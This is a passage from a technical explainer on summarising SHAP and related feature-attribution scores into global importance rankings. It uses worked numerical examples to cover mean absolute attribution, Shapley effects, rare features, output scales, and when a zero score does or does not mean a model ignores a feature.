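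The average size of the slope, E|∂f/∂x_j|, depends on the feature's units. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, describe it as a standard index in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs. Taking the absolute value again stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. But they note that slopes cannot rank features with different units. In the house model the slopes are the weights, so switching from square metres to square feet would divide the importance of floor area by 10.8.

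Statisticians have long ranked the features of linear models by |w_j| times the standard deviation. I_j gives the same order if all the features have distributions of the same shape. For a normal distribution, for example, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. (Squaring the scores before averaging gives the same order for any shape, which is why Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, and *CIMLA* (2023), a method for comparing causal networks, do that instead.)

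The feature's units drop out, but the output's units remain, and a classifier has several outputs one could explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines a model that is linear in the log odds. On that scale, the ratio of two features' importance equals the ratio of their weights times their standard deviations. No such formula exists for the probability or the final yes-or-no decision, so the paper uses a million simulated samples. The features' relative importance for probabilities matched that for log odds when the log odds varied little, and matched that for decisions when they varied a lot. This makes sense because the curve from log odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range, while over a long range most probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

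### What no longer adds up

Model A's bars added up to more than the typical gap between a prediction and the reference output, and the mismatch can be far greater. Suppose a model subtracts one of two identical columns from the other, and each column is +1 or −1 equally often. Every prediction is 0, and so is the reference output. Under interventional SHAP, the columns get attributions of +1 and −1 in some samples and −1 and +1 in the rest, so each has a bar of length 1 and the bars total 2.

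Some studies report mean absolute attributions as percentages. Mehradfar and colleagues, for example, divided each feature's mean absolute SHAP value by the model's total to compare three models. A 10% share on this scale is a tenth of the sum of the features' mean absolute SHAP values, not a tenth of a prediction or of the variance of the predictions.

Additivity over models, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) calls linearity, weakens as well. For mean absolute attributions, it becomes an inequality:

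I_j(f + g) ≤ I_j(f) + I_j(g)

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and take the models f = 3x₁ + x₂ and g = −3x₁ + x₂. In both models, the mean absolute attribution of x₁ is three times that of x₂. Averaging these values across the two models would rank x₁ first, even though it has no effect on their sum, f + g = 2x₂. Tree SHAP avoids this mistake within a forest because it adds up the trees' signed attributions before anyone takes absolute values.

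The consistency guarantee also covers only signed scores, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states consistency as an inequality between them. For example, suppose the model changes from f(x) = −2x to f(x) = −x, and the input x = 1 is explained against a baseline of 0. The marginal contribution and the score both rise from −2 to −1, which satisfies the axiom, but the score's absolute value falls from 2 to 1.

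The shorter bar is reasonable because the new model responds less to x, but the axiom doesn't guarantee it. A similar axiom about the sizes of contributions couldn't guarantee it either, because Shapley values would violate that axiom. For example, suppose we explain the input (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0) and change the model from x₁ to 2x₁ − 4x₁x₂. Before the change, x₁ contributes +1 whether it is added first or second. After the change, it contributes +2 if added first and −2 if added second. Both contributions have doubled in size, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0. Larger contributions do guarantee a larger score when, for each sample, they all share one sign before and after the change, as in the fever-and-cough models.

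### Merging several columns into one bar

Analysts often want a single bar for several columns. For example, one-hot encoding turns a colour with three possible values into three columns, each of which is 1 for its own colour and 0 otherwise. To get one bar for colour, an analyst can add the columns' scores for each sample and then take the absolute value, or take the absolute value of each score and then add. The second method never gives a shorter bar than the first. If the three columns score +1, −1 and 0 for a sample, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 2.

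Adding the signed scores is usually better than adding their sizes, because the total of the sizes depends on how the model expresses a rule. Suppose red, green and blue are equally common. One model adds 3 for blue, and another starts from 3 and subtracts 3 for red or green, so their predictions are identical. Adding signed scores gives colour a mean absolute attribution of 4/3 in both models, but adding sizes gives 4/3 in the first and 8/3 in the second, because the second model spreads the same rule over two columns.

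Nohara and colleagues call the merging of signed scores feature packing. They trained a model on 1,534 stroke patients, described by 1,714 features, to predict who would leave hospital with a significant disability. Ten of the features were scores for everyday activities at admission, and each had its own bar. Merged, they became the second most important feature, about level with the overall score for stroke severity. Nohara and colleagues measure importance by the variance of the scores, so for two columns the merged importance is

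Var(φ_i + φ_k) = Var(φ_i) + Var(φ_k) + 2 Cov(φ_i, φ_k)

On this measure, the combined importance of several columns is greater than the sum of their separate importances when they push the model's output in the same direction, and smaller when they push it in opposite directions. With mean absolute attribution, the combined importance can equal that sum but not exceed it.

Published descriptions of methods don't always specify the order of the steps. For example, Mehradfar and colleagues merged the contributions of columns that flag missing values with those of the original features, but their description fits either order.

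Even the sum of the columns' signed scores can differ from the score that the original variable would have had. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that they are equal "a common misconception". They can differ because splitting a variable into columns adds players to the game. For example, suppose f = abc, where the three features are independent and each average zero. Shapley's formula divides the product equally among them, so a and b together get two thirds. If a and b are instead treated as one variable, and so as a single player, that variable gets half.

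The paper recommends the Owen value, which divides the credit between groups first and then within each group. *groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as one player from the start, which also avoids computing a score for every column. It shows that the group's score matches the sum of the separate scores only under certain conditions. For encoded categories, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that treating the columns as a single player recovers the original variable's score.

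### Cancellation inside a single score

Taking the absolute value prevents scores from cancelling between samples, but effects can also cancel within a single score. Hiabu and colleagues break a model into a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each larger set of features. A feature's interventional SHAP score is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.3, x₁ has a main effect of +0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4 at the input (1, −0.7), so its score is 0. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding them.

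This can change the ranking. For example, adding a third feature gives f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃, where the features are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The score of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, which is +2 or −2 when x₂ = 1 and 0 when x₂ = −1. The mean absolute attributions of x₁ and x₂ are therefore both 1, and x₃ ranks first with 1.5. If we instead take the absolute value of each part before adding them, x₁ and x₂ each get 2 and x₃ ranks last. The second ranking better reflects the case x₂ = −1, where x₁ scores 0 even though switching it between −1 and +1 changes the output by 2.

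### Shapley effects, which do add up

The bars lose their total because the absolute value comes after Shapley's formula has divided up the prediction. Shapley effects remove the direction first. The statistician Art Owen proposed them in 2014, and Borgonovo and colleagues place them in a family of related measures. The value function is the variance in the output that a set of features explains:

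v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

No features explain none of the variance, and all the features together explain all of it. Shapley's formula therefore divides the whole variance among the features:

Σ_j Sh_j = Var( f(X) )

No feature's effect is negative, because knowing one more feature never reduces the variance explained. Dividing an effect by the total gives a percentage of the output's variance. The bars in a SHAP chart can't be read as percentages of variance.

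Shapley effects can be computed from scores for single samples by applying Shapley's formula to v_x(S), the square of the gap between the expected output given x_S and the overall expected output. The plain average of these signed scores is the Shapley effect, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Mase and others. A signed mean works here because squaring the gap already removes the direction of the change in output.

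*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) sets out the decomposition that links these measures. When the features are independent, the main effects and interactions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A feature's Shapley effect is then the variance of its main effect plus an equal share of the variance of each of its interactions. In the three-feature model, the main effects have variances of 1, 1 and 2.25, and the interaction has a variance of 4, split equally between x₁ and x₂.

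| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Size of each part taken separately | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₃ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |

Only the last total is a property of the model's output, namely its variance. Averaging the squares of ordinary SHAP scores gives 2, 2 and 2.25, which add up to 6.25 rather than the variance. The total differs because each feature in an interaction receives half of it, and squaring that half leaves only a quarter of the interaction's variance.

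Shapley effects are in squared units, such as squared dollars, and they require conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate when features are dependent. They are not additive over models either, since the variance of a sum of models is generally not the sum of their variances. Mean absolute attribution is in the output's units and uses scores the analyst already has.

The choice matters most when interactions are strong. If the features are independent and the model is additive, each SHAP score is the feature's main effect, so no interaction can cancel it. Ferrere and colleagues compared estimated main effects with SHAP-based explanations on several data sets and types of model, and found that the feature rankings were largely the same.

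## What does the average over samples hide?

The average combines how often a feature affects predictions with how large the effect is when it does. A mean absolute attribution of 1 can come from a feature that moves every prediction by 1, or from one that moves one prediction in ten by 10 and has no effect on the rest.

Take a linear model with two independent yes-or-no features. Feature A has a weight of 2 and is present in half of the samples. Feature B has a weight of 5 and is present in a tenth. Each SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, so A scores +1 when present and −1 when absent. B scores 5 × 0.9 = +4.5 when present and 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5 when absent. The mean absolute attributions are

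I_A = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

I_B = 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9

and A ranks first. The root mean square, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, puts B first:

R_A = √(0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 1²) = 1

R_B = √(0.1 × 4.5² + 0.9 × 0.5²) = √2.25 = 1.5

For any yes-or-no feature with weight w that is present in a share p of the samples, the mean absolute attribution is 2|w|p(1 − p) and the root mean square is |w|√(p(1 − p)). The mean absolute attribution shrinks much faster as the feature gets rarer. A feature present in 1% of samples would need a weight of about 50 to match A's mean absolute attribution, but only about 10 to match its root mean square. A matters more to a typical prediction, while B matters more to the predictions furthest from the average, so neither order is the correct one.

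The mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues trained in 2019 on data from 14,407 Americans has many features like B. In their dot plot, many medical tests have a long tail of dots on the right because the test result sharply raises the predicted risk for a few people. Such a test can have a short bar and still be the main reason for one person's prediction. The rare effects always raised the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that an out-of-range measurement can lead to an unusually early death in many ways, but that there are few ways to live unusually long.

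According to the SHAP documentation page *beeswarm plot*, the default order emphasises broad average impact over rare but strong impact, and users who want the latter can sort by the largest absolute score instead. In the two-feature model, the largest absolute score is 1 for A and 4.5 for B, so B would rank first. *NormLime* (2019) deals with LIME explanations that each use only some of the features. It averages a feature's absolute weights only over the explanations that use it, so rarity no longer lowers the feature's average.

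### Four rankings of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four ways of summarising a feature's SHAP scores. Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, was one of the co-authors. The four summaries are:

- Mean absolute value: the usual I_j.
- Range: the feature's highest score minus its lowest.
- Typical range: the 95th percentile of its scores minus the 5th.
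- Frequency in the top three: the share of samples in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

They applied all four to a model of the Adult data set (American census data from 1994) that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have extremely high losses. Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a mean absolute value of only 0.43 but is in the top three for 34%.

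The second model predicts the risk of death from health survey data. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count also has a large typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group, while a few outliers may explain the range of the red cell count.

Each alternative has its own weakness. One extreme sample can set the range. The typical range can miss a rare feature. If feature B were present in 4% of samples instead of 10%, its 5th and 95th percentiles would both be scores of people without it, and its typical range would be 0. The frequency in the top three is zero for a feature that always comes fourth, however close it is to third.

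Okeson and colleagues had begun by interviewing ten developers of machine learning models in the summer of 2020. The developers worked in fields such as medicine, finance and retail, and the interviews covered how they used explanation tools. The interviews were not specifically about rankings, but all ten developers used the ranking by mean absolute value. They used it to get an overall sense of a model, check the top features against their expectations, choose features for closer study, and explain the model to others. Some already knew that it undervalues rare features with a large influence, and one called ranking by importance "somewhat arbitrary".

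Seven of the ten took part in the main study. Three who worked with medical data saw the mortality model, and the other four saw the income model. Each first looked at a notebook with the usual bar chart, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for every feature. They said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions with a second notebook, which added the other three rankings.

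With the first notebook, most participants described the model using typically three to five highly ranked features. With the second, they began to doubt those answers. One said that the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" for each feature's importance. Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every list, such as age, and trusted those more. Five looked for disagreements between the lists to investigate. One of them found that outliers caused capital gain's high mean. Another checked diastolic blood pressure after seeing the top-three ranking and found patients with recorded values below 20, which are probably missing or mistyped. The beeswarm plots in the first notebook had already shown the full distribution of scores, but seeing them had not been enough to make people cautious.

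The main complaint was time. One participant said that people under pressure in industry might simply not look at the extra rankings.

The study is too small to measure how common any of these reactions are. All seven participants were experienced users who had less than an hour with the new rankings and saw only two data sets. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so a second look at the same model could explain some of the added doubt. The notebooks also included suggested uses for each ranking, which participants generally followed. Okeson and colleagues recorded what people said about the models but did not score whether it was right. Still, the blood pressure and capital gain findings show that a disagreement between rankings can reveal a real problem in the data.

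### Whose predictions go into the average?

Every explained sample has the same weight in I_j, so the overall bar is an average of the bars for each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a feature has a mean absolute attribution of 0.5 among adults and 5 among children, and children make up a tenth of the patients. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95, which is nearly twice the figure for adults and less than a fifth of the figure for children.

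The SHAP library can draw separate bars for each group, such as men and women. It can also find groups automatically, using a decision tree that splits the samples to best separate their SHAP scores. With two groups in the Adult data, the tree separates people with low capital gains from people with high ones. Capital gain is the feature with a high mean and a low frequency in the top three.

Subgroup rankings can differ greatly from the overall ranking. In *Survival machine learning models for predicting all-cause and case-specific mortality risk*, a study of people with fatty liver disease, age ranks first for death from any cause, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.176. Among middle-aged people, smoking ranks first at 0.065, and age falls to fifth at 0.017. Some of this drop is expected because age varies less within this group, and a feature that varies less gets smaller scores. The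 age groups also appear to have had separate models, so the figures can't be used to separate the effect of the population from that of the model.

The choice of outcome can matter as much. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* models two causes of death in people who have had cancer. An index of their other illnesses ranks second for cardiovascular death but near the bottom for cancer death. A single model of death from any cause would blend the two. The study also ranks features by cancer site and by time since diagnosis, but only for groups with at least 50 complete cases, since rankings from small groups are unreliable.

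In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for groups that share an explanation. In their introductory example, a decision tree predicts a disease from a patient's age and the fraction of relatives who have it. A feature counts as important for a patient if a small change in it would flip the prediction. Age is more important overall, but both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, and neither matters for older patients.

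Averaging ordinary SHAP scores within each group can still give wrong explanations, because the scores also depend on how the model treats samples outside the group. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove this in *Regional Explanations* for models that follow different linear rules in different regions. A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a hospital model outputs x₁ for outpatients and 4x₂ for inpatients. Half of the patients are in each group, and x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else.

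For an outpatient, the model's output does not depend on x₂, but with all patients as the background, the SHAP score of this feature equals its value, x₂. If patient type is already known when x₂ is added, the expected output does not change. If it isn't, there is still a one-half chance that the patient is an inpatient, so the expected output shifts by 2x₂. Each case covers half of the feature orders, so the score averages to x₂. By the same reasoning, x₁ adds x₁ in one case and x₁/2 in the other, so its score is 0.75x₁. The score for patient type is the remainder, 0.25x₁ − x₂.

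| Feature | Mean absolute attribution among outpatients, all patients as background | Outpatients only as background |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Patient type | 1 | 0 |

With all patients as the background, the only measurement the model uses for outpatients ranks last. Using only outpatients as the background fixes this, but patient type then scores zero, even though it determines which rule applies. The first column compares outpatients with patients in general, and the second compares them with one another.

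Meng and colleagues use the second kind of comparison. Their algorithm starts with random groups and recomputes each sample's scores with only its own group as the background. It then regroups the samples by their new scores and repeats the process until the groups stop improving. Amoukou and Brunel replace the SHAP scores with a measure of predictive reliance, which is how much worse each sample's prediction becomes when the model is trained without the feature. They then cluster samples with similar results and average within each cluster.

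A simpler approach is to cluster the samples by their ordinary SHAP scores. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) does this with simulated data and finds two groups within one class. In one group, the first feature had positive scores and the second had negative ones, and in the other the signs were reversed. The same two groups appeared with all three classifiers. A bar chart for the whole class would show that both features matter, but not that the class contains two groups.

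### Log odds or probability?

A classifier's output can be a probability or its log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The two rise and fall together, but not in proportion. Raising the probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log odds, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.6%.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the log odds of a disease are −1 + 2x₁ + 8x₂, where x₁ is a symptom that half of patients have and x₂ is a marker that a tenth have, independently of the symptom. The predicted risk is 27% for patients with neither, 73% for those with only the symptom, and more than 99.9% for anyone with the marker. For the log odds, the formula for yes-or-no features gives 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for the symptom and 2 × 8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44 for the marker. The other two rows come from applying Shapley's formula to the probabilities and to a yes-or-no decision with a 50% threshold.

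| Explained output | Symptom | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Decision | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The marker ranks first for log odds and second for the other two outputs. It adds 8 to the log odds of every patient who has it, but for a patient who also has the symptom, it raises the probability only from 73% to nearly 100%.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* reports such a reordering for a tree model after rescaling Tree SHAP's log odds scores to probabilities. The order can also stay the same. In the simulations of *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, both features are normally distributed, and the one with the larger effect on the log odds ranks first for every output. When that feature is twice as important as the other for log odds, it is 2.19 times as important for probabilities and 2.28 times as important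 for decisions. Even so, the top feature for log odds differs from the top feature for probability in 3.5% of the samples.

With gradient-based scores, the choice between explaining the probability and explaining the log odds changes how much each sample counts in the average. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the log odds multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Compared with a ranking by gradient times input for the log odds, the same ranking for the probability therefore gives a sample at 50% about 25 times as much weight relative to a sample at 99%.

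Language models offer a similar choice, because they give each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranks the tokens of a prompt three times, by their effect on the logit, the log probability and the probability of the token that the model produced, with everything else fixed. The rank correlations between the three rankings are only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. One reason is that a token's probability, unlike its logit, falls when the other tokens' logits rise.

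*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* recommends explaining the output people use, which is the decision if a bank accepts or rejects applicants and the probability if it estimates default rates. Log odds may be the better choice when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because the probabilities then hardly move whatever the features do. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that, for text models with such extreme probabilities, log odds are needed to recover how words act together or duplicate each other. The log-odds scores can be calculated from the same model outputs as the probability scores, so they need no extra runs.

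Stating that a chart uses log odds does not specify how it averages over the absent features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, so their average is 2. If we instead convert them to probabilities, average those, and convert the result back to log odds, we get 1.05. Either number can be used in Shapley's formula, but the resulting scores differ.

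### When a feature is a pixel or a word

A feature's average score may not describe anything if the feature represents different things in different samples. The age column in a table of patients contains an age in every row, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 in a set of photographs may be part of a horse in one and sky in the next.

Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, argue that averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel works if the images line up. Chest X-rays often line up naturally, and brain scans do after software has matched them to a common frame. For retina photographs, they only had to mirror the right eyes. They trained a network to recognise three eye diseases and averaged its heatmaps for each disease, giving more weight to images in which the network was more confident. They then averaged the three maps with equal weight.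 The data contained 3,261 images of diabetic retinopathy and 933 of retinal detachment, so an average over all the images would have counted the first disease about three and a half times as much as the second. They report that the resulting maps agree with medical knowledge.

In photographs of everyday scenes, the same object rarely appears in the same place. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, consider a model that tells horses from zebras by looking for a copyright watermark, which appears in most of the horse photos. If the watermark can be anywhere in the image, averaging the heatmaps spreads its score over many positions. If it scores 8 in every photo but is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, each corner averages only 2, so a patch in the centre that always scores 3 would look more important.

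Hinns and Martens therefore aggregate by name instead of position. A segmentation model divides each image into labelled parts, such as "grass" or "zebra". They edit one part at a time, such as by blurring it or changing its colour, and count how often editing each label's part changes the predicted class. They tested this on handwritten digits after giving each digit its own background colour. Changing the background changed the prediction for all ten digits, as it should for a model that had learned the colours. The method can only find things that the segmentation model has a label for, and the general-purpose model they used had 133 labels but none for watermarks. The counts also leave out any part that shifts the probability without changing the class.

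Text has the same problem with positions, since the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another. Analysts can group the scores by word instead, but then they have to decide how to handle differences in word frequency. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) points out that summing the scores favours frequent words, because small errors accumulate, while averaging over a word's occurrences favours rare ones. The formula for I_j divides the sum by the number of documents, which doesn't change the ranking, so it also favours frequent words.

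The Anchor method flags a word if the model would very probably make the same decision as long as that word stays in place, even when other words change. Suppose it flags "refund" in 90 of 100 occurrences, a misspelling in its only occurrence, and "the", by mistake, in 200 of 10,000. Ranking by count puts "the" first, and ranking by rate puts the misspelling first. "Refund", the word an analyst would most want to find, comes second in both rankings.

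Mor and colleagues instead estimate how likely each word is to be a genuine anchor:

q(w) = (1/α) × a(w) − (1/α − 1) × b(w)

Here a(w) is the word's share of all flagged occurrences, b(w) is its share of all unflagged ones, and α is the assumed probability that a flag is correct. The second term penalises words that often appear without Anchor flagging them. If these three were the only words and α were 0.5, "refund" would score 0.62, "the" 0.38 and the misspelling 0.01. In a deletion test on spam reviews of toys and games, removing the words chosen by this method lowered the predicted class's probability more than removing those chosen by count or by rate.

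## Does a score near zero mean that the model ignores the feature?

No. If a model ignores a feature, changing the feature's value never changes the output, so its interventional SHAP score is always zero. But a feature that the model uses can also score zero for one prediction, or even for every sample in the data. A feature may score low because it equals its baseline, matters only in rare samples or shares its credit with a duplicate. The way a method computes the score can also lower it, in the most serious cases to zero for a feature that the model uses.

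### Outputs that have levelled off

Gradient times input measures the slope of the output only at the explained input. For example, the function f = min(x, 1) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 0 × 2 = 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2 by the distance of 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The Shapley value with the same baseline is also 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to argue for integrated gradients.

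Averaging over samples does not always help. Suppose that x is 0 in half of the samples and 2 in the other half, so the output is 0 or 1. Gradient times input gives 1 × 0 in the first half and 0 × 2 in the second, so the mean absolute attribution is 0 even though the feature alone determines the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives scores of 0 and 1, and interventional SHAP gives −0.5 and +0.5, so the mean absolute attribution is 0.5 for both methods.

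A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is 0 at almost every input, and gradient times input would give every feature a score of 0 there.

Integrated gradients can miss a feature too, if the output happens to be the same at the baseline and at the input. With a baseline of 3, min(x, 1) scores 0 at x = 2 because the output is 1 at both points. The score is correct for this comparison, but it doesn't show that the model ignores x. Using several baselines makes such a coincidence less likely.

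### Effects that depend on other features

Shapley values are based on differences in the model's output rather than its slope, so they can be nonzero even where the output is flat around the input being explained. But they can still be small when a feature's effect depends on other features.

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, so flipping either bit always changes the output by 1. If both bits are fair coin flips, the reference output is 0.5. Learning the first bit leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the other bit is still unknown. Learning the second moves it to 0 or 1. Each bit therefore contributes nothing when it comes first and ±0.5 when it comes second, so its score, the average of the two, is ±0.25. In the model f = x₁, flipping x₁ also changes the output by 1, but its score is ±0.5.

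The scores shrink further as more features interact. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if an odd number of ten fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the bits are revealed one at a time, only the last one changes the expected output, by 0.5. Each bit comes last in a tenth of the orders, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.05. If the model also adds 0.2x₁₁, where x₁₁ is another fair bit, then x₁₁ ranks first with a mean absolute attribution of 0.1, even though flipping it changes the output by only 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the other bits.

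An analyst who discarded every feature with a score below 0.06 would keep only x₁₁ and lose almost all of the variance in the model's output. The ten bits together contribute 0.25 to that variance, and x₁₁ contributes 0.01. Shapley effects, which divide the variance among the features, would give each of the ten bits 0.025 and rank x₁₁ last.

### Contributions that cancel at one input

In the exclusive-or model, a feature's contributions are zero in one order and large in the other. In other models, the contributions can have opposite signs and cancel. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows this with a small regression tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the reference output is 3/4.

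For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. If x₁ becomes known first, the expected output rises from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of +1/4. If x₂ becomes known first, the expected output rises to 5/4, the average of 1 and 3/2. Adding x₁ then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The score of x₁ is the average of these two contributions, which is 0. x₂ contributes +1/2 when it becomes known first and 0 when it becomes known second, so its score is 1/4.

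When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. So x₁ is the only feature that can change this prediction on its own, but it scores 0 and x₂ gets all the attribution.

The same researchers have published several variations:

- *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) has a tree with four features, in which two of them together guarantee the prediction. Both score 0, while the other two score −0.042 and −0.208.
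- *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) has a tree with three features, in which one feature fixes the output and scores 0, while another scores −0.5.
- The 2026 paper also has a model with a continuous output, to answer the objection that such cases arise only in models with a few discrete outputs.

In all these examples, the expected outputs average over inputs far from the explained one, and the researchers chose the outputs for those inputs to make the contributions cancel. In the four-feature tree, for example, the last two features matter only when the first two are both 0, but in the explained input the first two are both 1.

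These scores are for single predictions, and a feature that scores 0 on one prediction can still have a mean absolute attribution above zero. In the two-feature tree, x₁ scores 0 at both inputs with x₂ = 1, but +1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0). Its mean absolute attribution over the four inputs is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 for x₂.

It is unclear how often such cancellation happens in practice. Huang (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that yes-or-no functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features, but the proof does not show how common they are among models trained on real data.

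### A different value function

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and propose replacing it. Their preferred version is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature tree at (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output and fixing x₂ does not, so the new score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the exclusive-or model, only fixing both bits guarantees the output, so each scores 1/2.

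Under this value function, fixing another feature never undoes a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel. A zero score therefore means that every contribution was zero. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the usual value function, the interventional expectation, can go up or down as more features become known, and that a zero Shapley value then does not imply that every contribution was zero.

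However, the new scores do not measure output influence. They have no sign, and they stay the same if the model's other outputs move further from the prediction being explained. If the tree returned −500 instead of −1/2, x₁ would still score 1 and x₂ would still score 0. For a model with a numerical output, the analyst also has to decide which outputs count as the same prediction. If outputs within 0.5 of each other counted as the same, fixing x₂ = 1 would also be enough to keep the prediction, since the output could only be 1 or 3/2. Each feature would then score 1/2.

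They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some types of classifier, even though a fast algorithm can compute the ordinary SHAP scores of those classifiers exactly. (NP-hard problems have no known fast exact method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.) Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling orders of features. It also uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. The set counts as sufficient if every sampled row with the same values for those features has the same prediction, so a small sample can make a set look sufficient when it isn't.

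*Rekindled* compares nuSHAP with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. For each prediction, the researchers ranked the features by nuSHAP score and by absolute SHAP score, then measured the overlap between the top of the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flower data, 0.31 for the Adult income data and 0.0 for the digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all their tests, but this assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is correct. The results show that the two methods disagree, as one would expect if they measure different things.

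No direct reply to this criticism seems to have appeared, but other researchers have argued more generally that different value functions answer different questions. *Null importance* argues that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that interventional and observational SHAP answer separate questions. By the same reasoning, a score of 1/4 for x₂ is not an error. The output of 1 is 1/4 above the reference output, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output if x₁ is unknown. The criticism does hold against reading a zero as proof that the feature played no part, which is how some early work on Shapley values for models described it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about measuring how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, takes the criticism seriously and suggests its own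 family of measures as another possible repair.

### A feature that scores zero on every real sample

A feature's mean absolute attribution is zero only if its contributions cancel at every sample. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can happen with interventional SHAP. In their main example, the data lie on a ring in the plane, so combinations of the two features that fall in the middle or the corners never occur. The function clearly varies with feature 1 on the ring, but the SHAP score of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring.

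They found the function with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. They divided the plane into a grid and gave the function one value per cell. SHAP scores are linear in these values, so requiring feature 1 to score zero in every cell on the ring gives a set of linear equations. They then solved for the values that satisfy these equations and maximise the difference in output between two cells with the same value of feature 2.

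A ring of only four points is small enough to check by hand. Let the samples be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely, and let the model be

f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

The output at each of these samples equals x₁, so it is 1 at (1, 0), −1 at (−1, 0), and 0 at the other two. The reference output is 0.

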